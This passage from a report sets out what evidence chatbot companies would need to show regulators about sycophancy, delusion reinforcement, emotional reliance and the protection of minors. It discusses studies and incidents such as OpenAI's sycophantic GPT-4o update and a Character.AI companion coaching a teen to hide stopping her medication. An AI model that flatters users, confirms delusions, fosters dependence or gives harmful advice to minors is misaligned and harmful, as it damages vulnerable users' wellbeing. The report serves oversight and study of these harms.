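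OpenAI also gave no sample size, classifier accuracy or uncertainty interval for its prevalence estimates. It acknowledged that small differences in measurement could change the estimates significantly, and that a system for detecting something this rare may produce more false flags than correct ones. But it did not say whether it had corrected for false flags. The hypothetical classifier above, with 99.5% specificity, would flag 0.5% of users even if none of them were in crisis.

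The two figures in the suicide column also use different definitions. The user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so readers can't combine them to work out how many messages each affected user sent.

The improvements are even harder to interpret. A 65% fall could be from 10% of relevant replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI didn't publish the rate before or after. The baseline for the production and automated comparisons was the GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025, but the experts compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the conversations for the automated tests because they were likely to produce bad replies, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that 8% of real users in crisis got a bad reply.

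*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies OpenAI's 0.15% figure for suicidal intent to the whole chatbot market, but warns that the resulting estimate may count a conversation lasting more than a week several times. It also notes that OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to 60% during 2024 and 2025, so the estimate depends more heavily on the assumption that other companies' users behave like OpenAI's. A companion app for lonely teenagers, for example, could have a much higher rate.

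### Later figures

In February, OpenAI's next update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), said that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and described new testing methods, but gave no new prevalence figures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gave more informative numbers in July, reporting how often several OpenAI models had given undesired replies in production.

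Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, replies that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000. Replies that encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, and replies that gave unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide fell from 5.0 to 3.7. These are rates of bad replies among all replies, so they can't be compared with the October 2025 shares of users and messages showing distress.

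The samples were about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, and an AI grader judged only the last reply in each conversation. In the GPT-5.2 sample, a rate of 3.5 per 100,000 is about seven replies, so the changes for delusions and self-harm could easily be due to chance. The increase for emotional reliance, from roughly 25 replies in the GPT-5.2 sample to 225 in the larger GPT-5.4 sample, is too large to be due to chance.

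This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 itself was worse, because the samples came from different periods. The GPT-5.2 sample ran from 11 December to the end of January, and the GPT-5.4 sample covered two weeks in March. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts during that time. The rates are also not corrected for the grader's errors. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 20,000 would produce five false flags per 100,000, which is about equal to the whole reported rate for delusions.

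The study covered only the "Thinking" versions of the models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Even so, it is much better evidence than a percentage improvement reported without a starting rate, because it gives dates, approximate sample sizes, exclusions and the rates.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages involving clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer test conversations. It ran these tests without the system prompt that Claude's users get, and it gave no rate for real use. Its 2026 guidance study measured real conversations and found sycophancy in 25% of those about relationships. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations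 and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000. Because the definitions and units differ so much, none of these figures shows whether Claude or ChatGPT is safer.

### Comparing one model version with another

A company that reports a falling rate should be able to show that the product improved. Several other changes can produce the same result.

The measured rate of a harmful behaviour can change even when the behaviour hasn't, most obviously because the company has changed its definition. If it stops counting replies that mention a helpline but also give dangerous advice, its rate will fall immediately. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and methods would change. A company can correct for this by applying the new definition to a stored sample of old conversations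 and publishing both series for the period when they overlap.

A classifier can also become less accurate when the model changes. Suppose it catches 90% of the old model's harmful replies but only 60% of the new model's, because the new model words them more subtly. If the true rate stays at 0.1% and the classifier flags no harmless replies, the observed rate will fall from 0.09% to 0.06%. Correcting both rates with the 90% figure would still show a false improvement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which using one set of accuracy figures for two models made the better one look worse, with an uncertainty interval that made this wrong result look reliable. The company therefore needs new human labels for each version of the model.

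The mix of users may also change. Suppose harmful replies occur in 0.20% of teenagers' conversations and 0.05% of adults'. If teenagers' share of conversations falls from 20% to 10%, the overall rate drops from 0.08% to 0.065%, although the chatbot is no safer for either group. Separate rates for each age group would show that neither had changed. A change in the mix can also raise the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowering users became more common in the feedback people sent Anthropic, but they couldn't rule out a change in who was sending feedback as the cause.

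Moving conversations between models has a similar effect. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This may well protect users, but it also removes the hardest conversations from the other models' figures, so those models would appear to improve even if they hadn't changed. Calculating one rate for the whole product avoids this problem.

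The cleanest comparison in live use is a randomised A/B test of the two versions over the same weeks, provided the company has no reason to think either version is dangerous. A safer option is to replay old conversations. The company takes a random sample of real conversations up to a user's message, has both versions write the next reply, and has graders assess the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Both versions respond to the same users and messages, so these can't explain any difference between the replies.

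Replay doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new reply or where the conversation would have gone. Williams and colleagues used a version of this method to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2. Across several releases, they correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least 1.5 times. But for emotional reliance they forecast 10.6 bad replies per 100,000, slightly below GPT-5.2's rate, and the rate in production was 32.1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts from simulated ChatGPT traffic. A regulator should also ask for the production rate measured after release.

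## Showing whether a product reinforces harmful beliefs

Psychiatrists and attorneys general mean different things by "delusional", so a company that counts delusional replies has to say which meaning it used. It also has to decide what its evidence can prove, since a transcript can show that a chatbot agreed with a user's false belief but rarely shows where the belief came from.

### What counts as delusional or sycophantic

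The standard American psychiatric manual defines delusions as a person's "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). In their December 2025 letter, the state attorneys general instead apply the word to a chatbot's output. They call an output delusional if it is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and they include outputs that make the chatbot sound human.

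These three invented replies show how much the choice matters.

| Reply | "Delusional output" in the letter | Delusion reinforcement | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." | Yes, because it is false | No | No |
| "I missed you. It was lonely here last night." | Yes, because it sounds human | Only if the user believes the chatbot is alive | Possibly |
| "You're right, the newsreader is sending you messages." | Yes | Yes, if the user is serious | Yes |

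The gap could be much wider in production. If 100,000 replies include 2,000 factual errors, 500 claims to have feelings and five confirmations of a user's delusion, with no overlap, the company could report either 2,505 delusional outputs or five, depending on how it defines the term. It should report both figures, because the low one alone could look evasive and the high one alone would not distinguish the five dangerous replies from errors such as wrong dates.

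The reply about the newsreader would be harmless if the user were writing a thriller, so labellers need to see the earlier conversation. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to get an AI labeller to distinguish role-play from users' actual beliefs.

Sycophancy is hard to define too. The attorneys general describe a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by validating doubts, fuelling anger or urging impulsive actions. Labellers can't see whether a model is pursuing approval, so researchers look at what it agrees with. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes agreement with false factual claims, uncritical agreement with a user's judgments, and alignment with a user's emotions.

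A test that covers only false facts would miss a good deal of flattery. In an example from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user but still flatters them. Another measure, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), covers cases with no right answer. Its three parts include excitement, which people tend to like, and obsequiousness, which they tend not to like. A company should publish the parts separately, because its overall score could improve only because the chatbot had become less cheerful.

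### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure to catch sycophancy before release is OpenAI's. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

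The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, offline tests on prepared prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

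By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would explain each update's known limitations.

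The episode shows why user approval is weak evidence of safety. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with at least moderate potential to distort users' beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

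People don't always want more flattery, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made an already sycophantic chatbot more sycophantic, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. A company can't assume that its users will notice and reject a sycophantic model, or that they will always prefer one.

A regulator looking into a similar release would want the testers' comments, the names of the people who read them and the reasons for going ahead. A useful record might read: "Two of eight testers found the model too quick to agree. We ran 400 more conversations on 22 April, found uncritical agreement in 31, and delayed the release."

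### Scripted and replayed conversations

One way to test for delusion reinforcement is to have another AI model play a troubled user. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations this way with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each 20 turns long. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, psychosis or mania, and fringe science. Research assistants graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as treating a delusional premise as true.

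The researchers ran half the conversations on the ChatGPT website and half through the API, the interface that lets software send messages to a model. Most testers use only the API because it is easier to automate. OpenAI offered these API versions for testing the website's models, but the results differed. GPT-4o's bad behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. A company that submits API results should therefore repeat at least some of the tests on the live product.

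The evidence should also include the test date, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5, tested through the API, showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, the API version with the same name showed far more good behaviour than bad.

On the website, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. A single average would hide this difference, which matters a great deal to someone whose condition is getting worse.

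Simulated users can behave oddly. One said it was in an ambulance and then at the hospital, yet kept typing, and ChatGPT-5 continued the scenario. The human graders agreed only moderately. The website tests used temporary chats, so they couldn't show the effect of ChatGPT's memory.

Researchers can replay real conversations instead of using an artificial user. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model wrote new replies, and an AI judge checked them for 16 behaviours, which the researchers grouped into categories. The table gives the share of replies in four of these categories.

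| | Original chatbot replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or friendly attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Help with self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but newer and larger models were not better on every measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment in 27.0% of its replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One version of xAI's Grok 4.20 produced delusional content in about 70% of its replies.

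The researchers chose conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use. This selection also helps explain why GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, did better in the replay. The replay lacked the original system prompts and memory, so it may understate how badly some products behave.

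Longer conversations made several results worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tested only short conversations would have reported the lower figure.

Another weakness of replay is that the new model takes over a conversation an older chatbot has already steered, when it might never have let the conversation get that far. Changes made to protect users' privacy may also have allowed some models to detect that they were being tested. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their makers have since released newer ones, so a company would need to run the test again on its current product.

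### Real conversations

Transcripts from people who report harm show how a chatbot behaved in the worst cases. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 such people and used an AI model to label them for 28 behaviours. In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. In 37.5%, they ascribed grand significance to users or users' ideas.

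The researchers checked the most sensitive labels by hand and confirmed 69 of the 81 user messages that the AI had flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, 33% in one place and 17% in another.

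The study is limited as evidence mainly because it has no comparison group. If chatbots also claim to be sentient in 20% of their messages to people who come to no harm, the 21.2% figure is not evidence of a link with delusions. Outside researchers can rarely get the transcripts needed to check this, but the company has them. It could compare people who reported harm with other users of similar age who talked about similar subjects for similar lengths of time.

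Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and rated each one's potential to distort the user's view of reality as none, mild, moderate or severe. They rated about 1,100 conversations (0.076%) as severe. A severe rating meant Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or given fabricated information, so the category is wider than delusion reinforcement.

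The researchers also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. The true figure is probably higher, because many people would never return to tell the chatbot what they had done. The 0.048% includes moderate cases, so dividing it by the 0.076% rate for severe cases doesn't give the share of severe cases that led to a false belief.

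The AI model that rated the conversations came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. By this measure, a rating of "moderate" counts as a match for "severe", so a regulator should ask how often the model and the human reviewers agreed on "severe" itself. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could miss a belief that grew over several weeks.

### Experiments on users' judgment

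Randomised experiments are the best way to show that an agreeable chatbot changes how people think, because each person's chatbot is chosen at random. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight turns, the people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

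The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading products did. In a separate comparison, 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Cheng and colleagues also found that advice had the same effect whether they told participants it came from an AI or from a person. Labeling advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect users from flattery.

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and the researchers found no effect on intellectual humility.

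The best evidence against the common fear that chatbots reinforce users' existing views comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. In their study, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, but the chats still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had expected the chats to push them apart.

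The different comparison groups help reconcile these results. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared using a chatbot with not using one. When they made their chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it still didn't push them further apart than having no chat. Sycophancy can therefore make advice worse even if the advice is still better than none.

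The right comparison depends on the legal claim. If a state argues that the company should have used a less sycophantic design, the company needs to compare the two designs. If the company argues that its chatbot benefits users overall, it needs to compare users with a group that doesn't have the chatbot. It can't use a favourable result from one comparison to answer the other claim.

None of these experiments measured delusions. Most people who join a study about investments or arguments with friends are not close to psychosis, and it would be unethical to give a deliberately sycophantic chatbot to people who are.

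### Does the chatbot cause the delusion?

A 40-year-old man might talk to a chatbot every night and come to believe that he is a prophet. The chatbot might have given him the idea, or he might already have had it and become more certain as the chatbot agreed. He might also have been entering a manic episode that would have happened anyway, and the sleepless nights of chatting were a symptom. The transcript could look much the same in each case.

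Reports of harm can't settle whether a product reinforces harmful beliefs. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) studied 185 accounts that a support group had collected from affected people and from their relatives, friends and partners. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of the accounts, and in 50 of those they also found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. They coded 44.9% of all accounts as a suspected first episode of mental illness and 11.4% as a worsening of an existing illness.

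This is weak evidence that chatbots often cause new illness. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, 54.7% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, while relatives and friends mentioned one for 8.9% of the people they described. The clinicians also often disagreed about which cases were first episodes (kappa 0.35). Morrin and colleagues say their data can't establish causation or prevalence.

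The timing suggests, but does not show, that changes to ChatGPT contributed to the harm. In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic update and gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations in April. But the update lasted only a few days, so it could hardly explain six months of cases by itself. Chatbot use was also growing, and the support group began collecting accounts in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent cases best.

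In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude validated users' existing beliefs more often than it invented false information. Users usually asked for confirmation, got it and built on it. That pattern is more consistent with a chatbot worsening distorted beliefs than creating them, although a user might have picked up the original idea in an earlier conversation.

In an individual case, investigators should put the person's chats, medical notes and messages to other people in date order. If a man told his sister in January that God had chosen him and first used the chatbot in March, the chatbot did not start the belief, but it might still have turned a passing thought into a fixed one. Investigators should check who first raised each new part of the belief, and whether the chatbot talked him out of any doubts he expressed.

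To find out whether chatbots cause delusions in general, researchers need to compare groups of people. They could compare how much people with a first episode of psychosis had used chatbots before their earliest symptoms with how much similar people without psychosis had used them over the same period. Later use shouldn't count, because someone in a manic episode may sleep less and chat more. Dated account records would be more reliable than memory.

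A company that already plans to replace a model with a less sycophantic one could run a stronger study by giving the new version to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest. Fewer new delusions in that half than among the other users would be evidence that the old version had helped cause them. If the difference appeared only among people who already had symptoms, the old version had probably made existing problems worse. No difference would be consistent with chatbots accompanying delusions without causing them, but it could also mean that the study was too small or that both versions were equally harmful.

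This kind of study has to be very large. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a study would need about 500,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.056%. A study of new cases would need even more users because new cases are rarer. The developer of a small companion app could not run a study this large alone.

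The study would also need a measure of users' health from outside the chats. People might stop confiding in a chatbot that disagrees with them, and the company would then see fewer signs of delusion even if nobody's health had improved. Surveys and medical records from users who agree to share them could help. If the company learns during the study that the old version is harming people, it should switch everyone to the new one.

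A regulator can prove deception without proving that anyone was injured. In an injury case, US law generally lets people claim for the worsening of an existing condition, so an earlier diagnosis is not a complete defence.

### What a sound submission would contain

No regulator appears to have published a list of the evidence it expects on this subject, so the checklist below is inferred from the FTC's 2025 order and the letter from the attorneys general. A small company that can't do everything at once should begin with the definitions, long test conversations on the live product and a full review of its serious cases, since none of these requires millions of users.

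| What to include | Basis in the demands |
|---|---|
| Definitions with borderline examples, and separate counts for the letter's "delusional outputs" and for delusion reinforcement | The letter's definitions |
| Each reward signal based on user feedback, with the date and reason for every change | The FTC's questions about training, and the letter's request to publish changes made after harmful outputs |
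| Results of sycophancy and delusion tests before each release, with thresholds set in advance | The FTC's questions about release decisions, and the letter's request for safety tests |
| Testers' doubts, and what the company did about them | The FTC's request for concerns raised by staff |
| Long conversations on the live product with memory switched on, with the date and version | The FTC's questions about each version and about monitoring after release |
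| Production rates with uncertainty intervals, broken down by age group, conversation length and version | The FTC's questions about monitoring and age groups |
| The AI judge's accuracy against clinicians' labels, including the cases it missed | The FTC's questions about detection methods and staff expertise |
| A timeline of each serious case, with the surrounding conversation and the company's response | The FTC's log of harmful outputs, and the letter's request for an incident log |
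| All studies of effects on users, including unfavourable results and those that found no effect, with the comparison group for each | The FTC's request for research |
| An explanation of whether the evidence shows that the product causes delusions, worsens them or only accompanies them | The FTC's definition of "Negative Impact", which covers both actual and potential effects |

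## Showing that children and other vulnerable users are protected

A company that says it protects teenagers has to show that it identifies them, that a safeguard then switches on, that the safeguard works, and that it keeps working in long conversations. Suppose 1,000 teenagers tell a chatbot that they want to hurt themselves. The company identifies 900 of them as minors, the safeguard switches on for 810 of those, and 729 get a suitable first reply. If 583 are still getting suitable replies an hour later, the company has protected 58% of the teenagers, even though no step failed for more than about 20% of the teenagers who reached it.

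### What specification 16 asks for

Specification 16 of the FTC's 2025 order deals with age limits. The company must set out its rules on who may use the product and each of its characters. It must also describe:

- every age check it uses or has considered, with any related research and its reasons for rejecting a method
- how it enforces its age limits, including when a user's message suggests that they are a child
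- every safeguard that switches on when a profile, message or complaint indicates a minor
- all tests and audits of these measures

A good explanation of why a company rejected some methods compares all the options on the same measures. For each option, the company could estimate how many minors the method would miss, how many adults it would wrongly restrict, what personal data it would collect and how many people would give up at sign-up. If the company recorded only how many people would give up, a regulator may conclude that it cared mainly about growth.

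The part about messages matters because children often reveal their age after lying about it. A user whose listed age is 21 may write "my mum won't let me stay up, I'm in year 8". The company should know how many accounts showed such signs, how many it reviewed and how long it took to act. Another specification covers which usage patterns trigger a review, such as the time of day or the user's language.

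### The two errors in an age check

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age. Users can declare their age or verify it with an identity document, or the company can estimate it from their behaviour or a photo. Each method will misclassify some minors as adults and some adults as minors.

Suppose a product has one million users, 10% of them minors. Its age predictor correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

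| | Teen version | Adult version |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The predictor misses 10,000 minors and puts 45,000 adults in the teen version, where they make up a third of users. The company could truthfully advertise 94.5% accuracy, but a predictor that classified every user as an adult would be 90% accurate.

Regulators mostly worry about the 10,000. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, considers it "flawed and inadequate" to rely only on the age that users declare at sign-up. Parents tend to worry about the same error. ParentsTogether, a parents' organisation, complained that Character.AI verified ages on existing children's accounts but not on new adult accounts, so a child could lie about their age. Privacy advocates give more weight to the 45,000 adults, who may have to submit a selfie or an identity document to correct the mistake,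 and to the monitoring of all one million users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports similar objections from adults whom ChatGPT had placed in its teen mode.

The company can miss fewer minors by wrongly flagging more adults, or the reverse. A stricter setting might catch 95% of minors but flag 12% of adults, which would protect another 5,000 minors and restrict another 63,000 adults. A regulator should ask for both error rates at the setting in use and at the settings the company rejected.

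The 90% figure may also hide the most important failures. Suppose 70,000 of the 100,000 minors gave their real age at sign-up, and the predictor caught 20,000 of the 30,000 who lied. It would have caught only 67% of the minors it was needed for. The company should report that figure separately.

Measuring these errors requires people whose ages are known. Wrongly flagged adults may come forward to verify their age, but missed minors have little reason to. A company could recruit consenting families, confirm the children's ages and check how the predictor classifies their existing accounts. It should also count users who first declared that they were under age and later passed an age check. In *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, eSafety criticised platforms for prompting children who had already declared an age under 16 to attempt age checks.

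### ChatGPT's age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was rolling out age prediction. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when they are usually active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If the system cannot determine a user's age with confidence, the user gets the safer version. Adults can restore full access with a selfie.

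OpenAI gave no error rates in that announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so the system would misclassify about 12 million of them if that rate applied to all. The consequences also depend on what the adult version allows. OpenAI was planning to let adults have erotic chats, and its own wellbeing advisers unanimously objected, partly because minors would find ways to access them. In March, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely.

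OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can also change. An account may therefore move to the teen version after months in the adult one. The company needs to record the date of each change. Otherwise it can't tell a regulator which safeguards a 15-year-old had during a dangerous conversation.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It automatically applies to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It has stronger default protections on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The teen version also has break reminders and a study mode that guides students through a problem instead of just giving the answer.

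OpenAI has added tests of its under-18 standards to its system cards, the reports it publishes on each model. These tests are useful evidence for the third step, whether the safeguard works. But they use deliberately difficult cases, so their scores are not failure rates among real teenagers, and they can't show whether a teenager was in the right version. Failure rates in real use from before and after the launch would help. OpenAI expected the rollout to take about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, so enrolling teenagers in random order would also have given it a comparison group.

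Eight states sued OpenAI about two months after the launch. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Safeguards introduced in August can't disprove an allegation about a conversation in May, but they may affect the remedy a court orders.

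OpenAI responded that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is weak evidence about the teenagers most at risk. If 1% spent five hours a day and the other 99% spent 12 minutes, the average would still be just under 15 minutes. The figure would also leave out minors whom the company had mistaken for adults.

### Tests with children's accounts

The state attorneys general relied heavily on one test of this kind in their December 2025 letter. In ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI. They chose 50 characters that would appeal to those children, each with at least 5,000 previous interactions. The researchers talked to each character for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five minutes. They then held longer conversations with the 26 characters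 that asked questions and offered their own ideas.

In 50 hours the researchers logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. They counted each harmful reply once, however long it was.

| Type of harm | Replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
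| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

In one conversation, a character told a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking antidepressants.

The study is strong evidence that Character.AI's teen safeguards failed in these conversations. The accounts were registered to minors and the researchers also stated an age in the chat, so the product had two signals of the user's age. ParentsTogether Action published the transcripts, so readers can judge the replies themselves. A few transcripts would contradict a claim that the product blocks sexual role-play with minors.

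But the study doesn't show how often real children have such conversations. The researchers picked the characters, dropped the less responsive ones and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. Calculating a rate from the 669 harmful replies would also require the total number of replies, since 669 is 11% of 6,000 but only 3% of 20,000. Many could have come from a few conversations, because one sexual role-play can produce dozens.

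There was also no comparison with adult accounts. A company could send the same messages from both kinds of account to see what its teen safeguards add. If 60 of 200 scripted conversations turned sexual on the adult account and 58 did on the teen account, the safeguard probably wasn't switching on, or hardly worked when it did. The company should report separately on scripts in which the child never raises the subject and scripts in which the child pushes for it. Regulators can open undercover accounts and run the same tests.

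Other testers have reached similar conclusions. Robbie Torney told the US Senate that the non-profit Common Sense Media had worked with a Stanford mental health lab to test leading chatbots from accounts modelled on teenagers (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reports that testers easily got round age limits and Character.AI's teen guardrails.

Character.AI has since ended open-ended chat for under-18s. If a company removes the feature for minors, protecting them depends almost entirely on identifying them, because a child who passes as an adult gets no teen safeguards.

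### Crisis responses

A company may report how many times its chatbot displayed a helpline, and California's companion chatbot law will require an annual count of crisis referrals. A product that made 20,000 referrals could have identified nearly everyone in crisis or missed most of them. The regulator also needs an estimate of how many users needed help, how many of them got it, and how many harmless conversations the safeguard interrupted.

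The detection method affects all three figures. Character.AI told Australia's regulator that it searched users' messages for a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm. In its under-18 version, it also ran a classifier on the chatbot's replies. A list will catch "suicide" but may miss "I won't be here on Monday", so test messages should include indirect wording, slang and spelling mistakes.

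Some children don't tell a chatbot when it upsets them. In an Australian survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 47% of those who had used a chatbot said that one had made them feel worried, unsafe or otherwise bad. Only 10% of that group told the chatbot how they felt every time or most times. A classifier that reads messages can't detect distress that children don't express in the chat, so a company also needs surveys, complaints and reports from parents.

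Young people also tell chatbots about crises other than suicide, including online sexual abuse. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports on an Adelaide University survey of almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18. Among victims of online sexual abuse, 18.7% had told an AI, but only 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. A suicide hotline number would be a poor answer to most of these disclosures. The company should test whether the chatbot takes the victim seriously, avoids blame and explains how to report the abuse or get images removed.

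Testers can check long conversations by sending the same crisis message at the 5th, 50th and 300th turn and comparing the replies. Even with a high success rate per message, a user who sends many messages can be likely to get a bad reply. If a chatbot responds suitably 98% of the time and its failures are independent, a child who mentions suicide 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad reply (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). Failures probably cluster, however, with some children getting none and others getting many. The company should therefore report the share of users in crisis who got any bad reply, as well as the share of replies that were bad.

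### Parental controls

Parental controls protect only the families that use them. For each setting, the FTC wants to know whether it was on by default, whether users had to opt in or out, and how many people in each age group opted in.

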